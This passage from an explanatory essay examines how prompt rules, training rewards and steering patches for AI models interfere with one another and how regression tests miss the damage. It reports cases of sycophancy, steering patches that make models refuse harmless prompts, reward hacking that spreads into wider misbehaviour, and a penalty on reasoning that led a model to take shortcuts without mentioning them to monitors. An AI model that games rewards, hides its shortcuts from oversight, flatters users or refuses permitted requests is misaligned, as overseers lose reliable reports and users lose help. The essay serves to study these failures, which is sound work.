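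Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12 percent of the satisfiable rule pairs conflict, but their 95 percent confidence interval, 4.6 to 11.6 percent, excludes that figure. Their table lists 26 conflicts for Sonnet, and 26 out of 216 is 12 percent, so the interval may be wrong. They also say that the count depends on the choice of significance rule and that the pattern is more dependable. The JSON rule interfered most with other rules in all three models. Otherwise, the difficulty of each pair was only weakly correlated across models, with rank correlations between 0.23 and 0.28.

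The same tests found many pairs that worked better than the formula predicts. For example, the models named their sources more reliably when another rule required an extra section where the sources could go. Sonnet had 42 such pairs and 41 conflicts (including the impossible pairs), and Gemini had 48 of each. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicts of the three, 36, although it collapsed the most. The paper's main text attributes the collapse to conflicts between instructions, but a caption in the appendix attributes GPT-5-mini's collapse to accumulation, which fits the data better.

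### Soft conflicts and the number of rules

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) call a pair of rules a hard conflict if no answer can satisfy both, and a soft conflict if an answer can satisfy both but only with difficulty, as when a model must write at least 300 words without repeating a word. They removed hard conflicts in advance and gave several open models, all now old, between two and ten rules at a time. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88 percent of the rules when given two and 66 percent when given ten.

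To explain the decline, the researchers tested every pair of rules separately and counted the responses that broke at least one of the two. A set's conflict score is the sum of these counts divided by the number of rules in the set. The average score rose from 0.24 for two rules to 2.03 for ten, which they take as a sign that conflict partly explains the decline.

However, the rise comes almost entirely from how the score is calculated. A set of ten rules has nine times as many pairs per rule as a set of two, so the score would reach 2.16 even if the average pair were equally difficult in both sets. The score also doesn't account for how often the model follows each rule alone. A rule that the model nearly always breaks will therefore seem to conflict with every other rule. The interaction formula would correct for this.

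The correlation between a set's conflict score and the share of rules followed, measured after an automatic revision of each answer, was −0.79 for sets of two rules and weakened to −0.37 for sets of ten. The figure for two rules means little because the pair test repeats the main test at that size. For sets of ten, conflicts between pairs of rules account for only about 14 percent of the variation. Elder and colleagues suggest that some conflicts involve three rules. For example, limits on the number of words, the number of sentences and the words per sentence are harder to meet together than any two of them. They also suspect that models simply struggle with larger numbers of rules.

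Kutomanov tested whether adding rules causes more mistakes even when the rules don't conflict. The model had to replace certain words in a meaningless text, and each rule applied to a different word. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, made more mistakes as the list grew. It could handle 37 or 38 rules while getting 95 percent of the replacements right.

In ordinary prompts, it is hard to tell whether a model breaks a rule because the task has become harder or because it has lost track of the rule. Kutomanov points out that every new rule about a text leaves fewer acceptable answers for the others. In one earlier experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of code to 79 characters 97 percent of the time when that was the only rule, but 2 percent of the time when the prompt included five other style rules. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99 to 20 percent. These figures don't show how much each effect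 contributed to the drop.

### Experiments that found little interference

In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rule file told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". The comment is a good test because no model ever wrote it without being told to. McMillan varied the rest of the file and checked how many functions had the comment.

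The length of the file made no detectable difference. The agent marked 60 percent of functions when the file had 25 lines, 65 percent with 100 lines, 68 percent with 250 and 64 percent with 500. When the rule was moved from the top of a 250-line file to the bottom, the figure fell from 68 to 62 percent, but the drop could have been chance. Spreading the guidance over several files had no clear effect either.

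In another condition, a second file contradicted the rule by forbidding comments inside functions except documentation. The agent still marked 64 percent of functions, the same share as without the contradiction.

A study can also miss an effect because it is too small. For file length and contradiction, McMillan's Bayesian analysis favors "no effect" by a factor of between ten and twenty. The results for position and number of files have no such support, and the study could rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points. The agent's compliance was also low enough that it could have fallen further. The agent marked 84 percent of functions when it built a simple button but only 45 percent when it reorganized a sidebar, and the odds of a marker fell by an average of 5.6 percent with each further function in a session.

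Agents generally do not ignore their rule files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90 percent of their choices.

McMillan found that agents were no less likely to put a marker comment inside a function (rule A) when a second file prohibited comments there (rule B). But every function with the marker broke rule B, and the study did not count those violations. An agent can't follow both rules in the same function, so P(A and B) is zero, and by the interaction formula the two rules conflict as much as possible. Anyone who had added rule B as a patch would have found that it often failed.

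Mitsui's main experiment also found little damage. It covered 51 pairings of a programming task with a model, each with one recorded decision about how the function should behave. Adding 11 unrelated rules overturned the decision in three pairings. Rules that Mitsui wrote specifically to oppose the decisions also overturned three, and ten of the twelve opposing rules had no effect.

In these 51 cases, the models would have made the same decision without any rule, so the rule made little difference. But opposing rules also did no harm in 19 further cases where the decision went against the model's usual behavior. A more serious limitation is that every task was a small function with a single open question and no code in common with the others, which left few opportunities for rules to conflict. Mitsui acknowledges this and does not conclude that checking for conflicts is unnecessary.

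Some results are mixed. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) measured how often three families of open models picked one side when instructions conflicted. Going from one to three groups of conflicting instructions, among eight in total, made no clear difference. Going from two instructions to twelve lowered that rate by about 18 percentage points in the Qwen 3.5 family, with most of the drop coming from one layout, but had no clear effect in the other two families.

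### Rules that share an output

The results are easier to reconcile if interference depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of output. Most of Anand and Chattaraj's instructions constrained one short answer. McMillan's marker takes up a line of its own, and most of the other lines in the file were about something else, so lengthening the file did not reduce the room for the marker.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, tested something close to this on newer models. They asked for documents on a given topic. In some tasks, each rule applied to one section, such as writing it in German or using the word "tournament" three times. In others, every rule applied to the whole document. The scores run from 0 to 1:

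| Model | Rules for separate sections | Rules for the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The strong models did worse when rules applied to the whole document than when they applied to single sections, even though the whole-document tasks had roughly a tenth as many rules. Rules in other sections barely affected these models. When Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of rules in one section fixed and added rules to the others in steps, that section's score fell by 0.4 to 1.5 percent per step for four of the strong models and by 5.5 percent per step for GPT-5 nano.

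GPT-5 nano is also the only model in the table that did better with rules for the whole document. Strong models seem to have trouble mainly when rules compete for the same text, while weak ones also have trouble with the number of rules. This would explain why GPT-5-mini collapsed in the stacking benchmark despite having the fewest conflicts. The comparison is not clean, though, because the two kinds of task did not use the same rules, and another language model, which agreed only moderately well with people, judged part of the results. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have since had successors, so the gap may have narrowed.

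Another recent test shows how much interference between rules depends on removing contradictions first. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models up to three formatting rules over the course of a conversation. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules in 48 percent of the tasks. Most models succeeded about a third as often with three rules as with one, which is better than independence would predict. A model that succeeds 41 percent of the time with one rule should succeed 7 percent of the time with three independent ones (0.41 cubed), but a third of 41 percent is about 14. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, which eliminated impossible combinations. As in McMillan's study, how early a rule appeared made no difference.

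When a prompt contains many more rules, the share of responses that follow all of them falls faster than multiplying the success rates for individual rules would predict. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 followed every rule in 94 percent of its essays when there were ten, 75 percent when there were 20, 24 percent when there were 40 and none when there were 80. If the rules were independent and equally difficult, the figure for ten would imply 88, 77 and 60 percent for the longer lists. The gap is more striking because every added rule required or banned particular words, and Eliav considered such rules easier than the five structural rules in every prompt. All the required words also had to fit into an essay whose length was restricted to a fixed range. The collapse occurred whether the rules were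 presented as a table, a bulleted list or running prose.

Many behavior patches apply to the whole answer, and the strong models did worst on rules of that kind. But many patches are also prohibitions, which models seem to keep following relatively well when they have other demands to meet. In the stacking benchmark, models followed the bans on question marks and on the word "however" better than most other rules in large stacks. Kutomanov also describes an experiment by Mittal in which giving a model a second, difficult task hardly affected its compliance with prohibitions. A model can obey a ban by leaving something out, which takes no space from the other rules. But it may leave out something the customer needed, as the owner of the ten-day-old lamp found.

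## How patches in training data and rewards change other behavior

A training patch changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute every answer, none of which is used only for refunds. Training the furniture shop's model on refund conversations will therefore also change how it talks about lamps, homework and the weather, though usually too little for anyone to notice.

### Why a training patch has no boundary

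Each step of reinforcement learning nudges the weights in the direction that makes a rewarded behavior more likely. Suppose a developer rewards a behavior in setting A and never trains the model in setting B. Let g_A be a list showing, for every weight, how strongly a small increase would raise the model's tendency toward the behavior in A, and let g_B be the same list for B. A training step of size η changes the weights by η × g_A, so its effect in the other setting is roughly

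change in B ≈ η × (g_A · g_B)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the products.

In a toy model with two weights, where g_A is (3, 1), g_B is (2, −1) and η is 0.01, the tendency rises by 0.01 × (9 + 1) = 0.10 in A and by 0.01 × (6 − 1) = 0.05 in B. B gets half the effect without any training examples. The spillover is zero only if the products add up to zero. If their sum is negative, training makes the behavior rarer in B.

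The formula approximates one small step, and real training takes thousands, but it still suggests where to expect trouble. Two conversations that differ only in a paragraph of instructions use most of the weights in much the same way, so a reward applied in one will probably carry over to the other. A developer can counter this by adding training examples from setting B, but only if they have thought of that setting.

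### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such spillover. ChatGPT used to let users choose a personality, including "Nerdy". The system prompt for Nerdy described an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. OpenAI also trained its models to adopt this personality, using a reward signal that favored answers in the right style. The signal gave especially high scores to metaphors about creatures, which no one had intended.

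The first signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

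Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had just picked up a trend from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

The investigators then compared pairs of reinforcement learning outputs that answered the same task, where only one output in each pair mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The Nerdy reward tended to score the output with the creature higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. Since it didn't do so in the rest, this was a consistent tendency rather than a rule that someone could have found by reading the reward's instructions.

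This explained the goblins in Nerdy answers, but a third of all mentions came from elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. For example, if goblin mentions rose from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100 Nerdy answers, and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 ordinary answers, both rates would have tripled, but most users would still never have seen a goblin mentioned.

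Fine-tuning data then carried the habit from one model to the next. The reward had made goblins more frequent in the model's outputs, so more of them appeared in the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, and a model trained on those examples mentioned goblins more readily. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

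This second route may matter more than the reward itself. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from its initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise and does not claim that the finding applies to other companies' models.

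There is direct evidence that the Nerdy reward favored creatures, but less direct evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training to everything else. Creature mentions would also have risen both with and without the Nerdy personality if some other reward or dataset had favored them in both settings. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would settle the question, but OpenAI's account includes no such run. OpenAI does report that GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy option, mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality, as one would expect if the habit had passed through the training data.

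The Nerdy reward was part of a feature, not strictly a behavior patch. But a reward meant to stop a failure changes the weights in the same way, and its designers would find it just as hard to predict which incidental habits it reinforces.

### The prompt line against goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal that favored mentions of goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they immediately noticed its tendency to mention goblins, and the company added an instruction to the agent's prompt to suppress this.

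This is the first step of a mild correction cascade, since the instruction makes sense only while the model has the habit. A model trained on the filtered data may have no unusual interest in goblins, and the instruction will then add a few words to each session and perhaps annoy someone programming a fantasy game.

The line is also easy to find because it contains the word "goblins". For users who want to remove it, OpenAI published a command that deletes every line containing that word from Codex's instructions and then starts Codex. Few patches contain such a distinctive word, and even fewer have a published explanation of why they exist.

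The data filter is harder to inspect than a prompt line, because nobody can tell from the finished model which examples its developers left out. The choice of words to filter also matters. OpenAI found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, so filtering them the way it filtered goblins would mainly have removed good examples.

### Rewards that are harmless one at a time

The goblins came mostly from a single reward, but OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes caused the flattery in the GPT-4o update, including the reward based on users' ratings and better use of the model's memory of earlier conversations. For each update, the company tests many small adjustments independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result.

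Even if two rewards have no influence on each other, they can be harmless separately and harmful together. Reinforcement learning favors whichever reply has the higher total score. Suppose an honest reply and a flattering reply receive the following totals (the numbers are invented):

| Rewards in use | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward and user ratings | 1.00 | 0.96 |
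| Main reward and a reward for using memory | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| All three | 1.20 | 1.24 |

The two new rewards favor flattery by 0.16 and 0.08 points. The main reward's advantage of 0.20 outweighs either one alone, but not their total of 0.24. A team that tested each addition separately and looked only at which reply won would therefore approve both. If the team also looked at the margin, it would see it shrink from 0.20 to 0.04 after the first addition and might ask whether that was enough to offset the second.

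OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could have delayed the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called that the wrong decision. User approval was a poor check on this change because the update had trained the model partly on user approval.

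OpenAI said the ratings in particular, which can favor agreeable answers, had probably made the sycophancy worse. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not report results from leaving out one change at a time, so the ratings alone may have been enough to cause the problem.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public statement about the update, that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects. Its planned remedies included changing its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy. These changes are new patches, and a model that learns to avoid flattery could also withhold deserved praise.

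### Two safety patches on one model

One way to limit spillover is to leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained short prefixes that a customer can attach to a model or remove. Each prefix consists of 50 "virtual tokens", which are lists of numbers like those the model uses internally to represent words, placed before the user's input. The researchers adjusted only these numbers. They first trained the prefix to make the model imitate a safer model's answers, and then to make it favor those answers over its own earlier ones.

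For Llama-2-7B, an old model with about seven billion weights, such a patch has roughly 200,000 numbers. Making it took less than two hours on a graphics processor, and its file is under 5 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the full model. It falls between a prompt line and a training patch, because a user can remove it as easily as a prompt line but nobody can read it.

The researchers made one patch against toxic text and another against gender bias, then attached both, trying each order. They also trained a single patch of twice the length for both purposes. The second column below gives the share of prompts that drew at least one toxic response over repeated tries, and the third gives the share of sentences with a gendered word such as "he" or "her". The last column measures how unevenly the model divides its probability between female and male words for the next word, where 0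 means an even split.

| Patches attached | Toxic responses | Gendered sentences | Hidden imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 34% | 0.70 |
| Toxicity | 0% | 30% | 0.36 |
| Bias | 0% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Toxicity, then bias | 0% | 6% | 0.48 |
| Bias, then toxicity | 0% | 28% | 0.66 |
| One patch trained for both | 2% | 12% | 0.25 |

The order of the patches made a large difference. The bias patch kept about 86 percent of the reduction in gendered sentences that it had achieved alone when it came after the toxicity patch, but only 18 percent when it came before. In the latter case, the hidden imbalance also returned almost to its original level. Arif and colleagues' claim that the combined patches retain the benefits of the separate ones is true only when the toxicity patch comes first. A likely reason is that each patch was trained to work directly before the user's text, and putting the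 bias patch first left 50 unfamiliar tokens between it and that text.

The toxicity patch seems to have kept working in both orders, but the test could hardly have detected a failure, because the bias patch alone eliminated toxic responses. The task was also apparently easier than the paper's main toxicity test, in which the same model gave toxic responses to 99 percent of prompts without a patch and 12.5 percent with the toxicity patch.

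The patch against gendered language may also stop toxic language because it makes the model less responsive to what the user wrote. Examples in the paper's appendix suggest this explanation. The researchers gave another model, Vicuna-7B, the openings "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and". Without a patch, the model continued with remarks about the color gray in the first case and stamps in the second. With the bias patch, it described the friend both times as very social, outgoing and fond of traveling, which is neither toxic nor sexist but ignores the opening. Two examples from a different model prove little about the results in the table, but they show why a side effect that looks beneficial needs checking too.

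Arif and colleagues' results with two patches suggest that adding a patch can undo an earlier one even when the weights don't change. They list interference among larger numbers of patches as an open question.

### Damage to harmless prompts

The same researchers made a third patch to get models to refuse harmful requests. On a test of 320 harmful requests, it reduced three models' rate of unsafe answers from about 70 percent to zero. A model that refused every request would get the same score, so this result doesn't show whether the patch also made the models refuse harmless requests.

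In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) devised a measure to distinguish these two outcomes. They gathered prompts from 37 public collections of harmful requests and put 15,314 of them to eight open models. From the 122,512 answers, they selected 400 failures that someone might want to patch, where a model gave clear, usable help with something harmful.

The researchers then had a language model write 29 variations on each failed prompt. Nineteen are still harmful, such as paraphrases, translations and misspelled versions, and the patched model should refuse them. The other ten are harmless, and the model should answer them. Five of these keep the form of the original request, and five keep its alarming words. For example, one original prompt is about how to make a pistol fire silently with common tools and everyday materials. A harmless variation with the same form might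 be about how to make a desk chair roll silently with common tools, and one with the same words might be about why pistols are so loud.

The patches in this study use activation steering, so they are not training patches either. Activation steering adds numbers to the model's internal state while it computes an answer, to push it toward refusing. One method, AST, pushes equally hard on every prompt. CAST pushes only when the internal state resembles the pattern for harmful prompts, and AlphaSteer learns how hard to push under a constraint meant to protect harmless uses. The last column of the table gives the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

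| Method and model | Harmful prompts refused, before and after | Harmless neighbors answered, before and after | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer, Qwen 3B | 40% → 93% | 99% → 94% | −4.9 |
| AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B | 32% → 73% | 99% → 96% | −10.3 |
| CAST, Mistral 7B | 32% → 68% | 99% → 91% | −1.2 |
| CAST, Llama 8B | 31% → 82% | 97% → 71% | −0.1 |
| AST, Gemma 4B | 18% → 87% | 99% → 28% | −17.2 |

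CAST on Llama 8B barely changed the exam score, but the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless neighboring prompts. Someone who checked only general ability would have missed this side effect. AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B had little effect on the neighboring prompts, but it lowered the model's score by almost five points on an exam unrelated to harmful requests. CAST on Mistral 7B did fairly little damage of either kind, but the model failed to refuse about a third of the harmful prompts.

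On Llama 8B, AlphaSteer rarely made the model refuse harmless prompts because they contained a dangerous word, but it often made the model refuse them because they had the same form as a harmful request. Testing only innocent questions about pistols would have missed most of these mistaken refusals.

A classifier labeled which answers were refusals, and its labels matched human labels on 92.6 percent of the 202 answers checked. It missed refusals slightly more often than it wrongly flagged them, so the true damage may be slightly greater than the table shows. The models are small, and results for steering may not hold for retraining, but the same measure would work for any patch. For the furniture shop, the harmless cases similar to the old sofa would include the ten-day-old lamp.

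### A penalty that hid the failure

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. They look especially for shortcuts, also called reward hacks, such as writing a program that prints the number a test expects without computing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

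Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, section 3.4.5.2), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions that indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the beginning of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

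If the features are a fair guide to the real number of shortcuts, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the beginning. Silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The model still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but in different or fewer words. Anyone who judged the penalty by word counts would have thought it had cut the problem by more than half, when the problem had grown by a quarter.

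Google found the effect by examining an existing small run, which was not a planned experiment or part of any production model. In a similar run, done after Google had hidden the reasoning from the process that assigned the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate throughout. So the model in the first run probably stopped mentioning them because of the pressure on its reasoning, not because it had gained practice.

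OpenAI had seen something similar in 2025, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026). When researchers penalized a model's reasoning for containing plans to cheat, the model cheated less often but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in its reasoning. Developers then lose evidence that helps them catch cheating. In the same research, a monitor that saw only a model's actions caught 60 percent of one kind of cheating, while a monitor that could also read the reasoning caught 95 percent.

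Penalizing a model's written reasoning creates an unusual kind of technical debt because it removes the evidence that would lead anyone to investigate. The goblins, by contrast, became more conspicuous until someone investigated. The penalty also makes other patches harder to evaluate, since developers would normally check whether a fix for cheating has worked by looking for cheating in the reasoning.

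### What a narrow rule may teach a model about itself

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that describes the character and values it wants the model to have. The document makes a broader argument against narrow rules, using the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. This advice is usually harmless or good, but sometimes it doesn't help the person. Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow the rule even then might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

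When the rule helps people, a caring model and a self-protective one would give the same answer, so those training examples don't favor either character. When the rule doesn't help, only the self-protective model would recite it. If training pushes the model toward the character that best accounts for all the examples, these cases would make it more self-protective. It could then become evasive about medical or legal questions, which the rule never mentioned. For this reason, Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and train the model's judgment, and it keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences or where predictability matters most.

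By this argument, training a model on "never promise a refund" would be riskier than putting that instruction in a prompt. The owner of the ten-day-old lamp is entitled to a refund, and a model that learns to avoid saying so might also learn to put the shop's interests ahead of the customer's, and then fail to mention a warranty.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that training one behavior can change others. In one study, researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from a real company's production training, where the cheats worked. Once the model cheated successfully in more than 2 percent of its attempts, its scores for misaligned behavior began to rise on all six evaluations. When the researchers discouraged cheating in a comparison run on the same tasks, the scores did not rise.

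When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehavior disappeared. Training rewarded the same actions in both cases, but they were evidence of bad character only when the model had not been told they were acceptable. This result is the most relevant one because Anthropic's argument depends on that distinction.

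The findings on cheating are only indirect evidence about the rule on professional help, because a model has read many times that cheating is wrong, while recommending a therapist is at worst unhelpful. A direct test would train one model on the bare rule and a second on similar conversations in which the recommendation depends on the person's needs, then compare the two on unrelated topics. The spread of goblins also suggests that a model can pick up a widespread habit without changing its character. OpenAI reported more creatures in the model's answers, but no sign that it had become less honest or less helpful.

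The penalty in the cheating study's comparison run was a narrow correction that stayed fairly narrow. It discouraged cheating without making the model worse on any of the six evaluations. Google's penalty had much the same purpose, but it also applied to the model's description of what it was doing, and the model could satisfy that part by leaving things out. A developer who penalizes false promises of a refund faces the same choice. The model can do well by checking the date if the reward compares each promise with the order record, but if the reward only checks for the word "refund", the model can do well by promising people their money back in other words.

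## How regression tests catch or miss the damage a patch does

In April 2026, one line in Claude Code's system prompt made it slightly worse at programming. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, engineers added the line because Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much. The line limited text between tool calls (the agent's individual actions, such as opening a file or running a command) to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. The engineers tested the change for several weeks, saw no regressions in the evaluations they ran, and released it with the model on April 16.

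By then Anthropic had been looking into complaints about Claude Code for more than a month. Its engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, this time using a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limits lowered scores by 3 percent for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line containing those limits on April 20.

### Why the damage was hard to see

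A regression test reruns cases that worked before a change to check that they still work, so it can find damage only in the kinds of cases it contains. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that the original evaluations were too narrow, which would explain why a broader set found the drop. Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. If so, a word limit would probably do most of its damage on hard problems, and a test set of mostly easier ones could miss it. But Anthropic has not published the contents or size of either set, so the original may have included the right kind of problem but too few examples of it.

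Anthropic says the line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. Rules in the same prompt interfere with one another, so a test run early in those weeks could have been accurate for the prompt at the time but wrong for the one Anthropic released.

User complaints were a poor guide because Claude Code had three separate problems that spring:

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
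|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The lower effort setting and the bug overlapped for twelve days, and the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so two people using the same model on the same day could have different experiences. The length limits arrived six days after Anthropic fixed the bug and overlapped with neither problem, but someone reading complaints would probably have seen them as the same problem continuing. The limits also arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so its users had no earlier version of it to compare. Anthropic says it had trouble telling the first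 reports from normal variation in feedback, and that its employees didn't reproduce the problems at first when using the product themselves.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test what individual lines contribute. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and it plans to have more employees use the public build. Guidance in its CLAUDE.md file says that a change meant for one model should apply only to that model. The length limits were meant to fix a habit of Opus 4.7, but they also restricted two models that didn't have it.

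Changes that might make the model less capable also get a "soak period", a wait for problems to surface, and a gradual rollout that starts with a small share of users. If Anthropic chooses those users at random, it can compare them with everyone else on the same day to separate the patch's effect from anything else that changed that week.

Removing the line may not have removed every instruction of its kind. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after April 20 and wrote a hook, itself another patch, to counteract them. The user reported better results with the hook, but this is one person's experience without a controlled comparison.

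### Counting what a patch breaks

Suppose the furniture shop has 1,000 test conversations, and its assistant handles 800 of them correctly. A patch repairs 40 of the failures and breaks 25 conversations that used to go well:

| | Passes with the patch | Fails with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 775 | 25 |
| Failed before | 40 | 160 |

The total rises from 800 to 815, so a team that looks only at totals will see an improvement and miss the 25 broken cases, which are called negative flips.

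McNemar's test is the standard way to judge whether such a change in the total could be luck. It ignores the 935 cases with the same verdict both times, because they carry no information about which version is better. If the patch made no overall difference, each of the other 65 would be as likely to be a repair as a breakage. The test statistic is

(repairs − breakages)² / (repairs + breakages) = (40 − 25)² / 65 = 3.46

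which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. In other words, a patch with no overall effect would produce a split at least this uneven about 6 percent of the time. By the usual 5 percent standard, the team can't quite conclude that the patch improved the total. Even a very small p-value would say nothing about whether 40 repairs are worth 25 breakages.

Some flips happen without any patch, because a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. If it passes a case 90 percent of the time, it will pass the first run and fail the second 9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.1). A test set with 100 such cases should show about nine negative flips when nothing has changed. Running the old version twice gives a baseline number of flips, and running each case several times shows which flips are real.

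The measure comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) gave the example of an improved photo program that makes new mistakes on a user's old pictures. Each new mistake feels like a step backward, even if the program makes fewer overall. They defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong, which is 2.5 percent in the shop's example. They also trained the same network twice from different random starting points. Each version was right on 78.3 percent of the images, but on 10.4 percent only one was right, so replacing one version with the other would break 5.2 percent of all cases and fix just as many.

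Yan and colleagues reduced this churn by training the new model to imitate the old one, giving extra weight to the examples the old one had classified correctly. In one experiment, this lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4 to 2.4 percent with almost no change in accuracy. Only a company that trains its own model can use this method.

Other researchers extended the measure to language in 2021. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, applied it to updates of small open language models. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new model chose the howler monkey. On a set of 164 programming problems, the new model in each of five updates failed between 10 and 17 that the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu divide flips by the number of cases the old model got right, which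 would make the shop's rate 3.1 percent.

They also tried to predict which cases would flip, using signals such as the new model's confidence or how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Some signals helped, but none was best for every kind of task or update. A team that wants to know what a patch broke still has to rerun the old cases.

### How many cases a test needs

A test set can contain the right kind of case and still miss a loss because it is too small. Let p be the share of cases that change verdict in either direction, and d the net fall in the pass rate that the team wants to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent standard, the number of cases is roughly

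n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × p / d²

where 1.960 comes from the 5 percent standard and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses the same approximation to work out the smallest difference a test can reliably find.

If 10 percent of cases change verdict and the pass rate falls by 3 points, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0009, or about 870 cases. The patch would break about 57 of them and repair about 30. With only 200 cases, the team would detect the same fall about 27 percent of the time. Smaller falls take many more cases to detect because the formula divides by the square of d, so a fall of 1 point would take about 7,850 cases.

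These figures assume that the team runs the same cases with and without the patch. If each version ran on a separate set of cases, detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent would take about 2,900 cases per version. Pairing helps most when the two versions rarely disagree, which is usually true of a one-line patch. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a median efficiency gain of 2.15 times across 40 pairs, even though it compared different language models.

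*Judging the Judges* (2026) recommends reading a difference that isn't significant on its 400 cases as "no evidence of effect at n=400", not as "no effect". The same caution applies to "no regressions" after weeks of testing, where the number of relevant cases matters more than the number of weeks.

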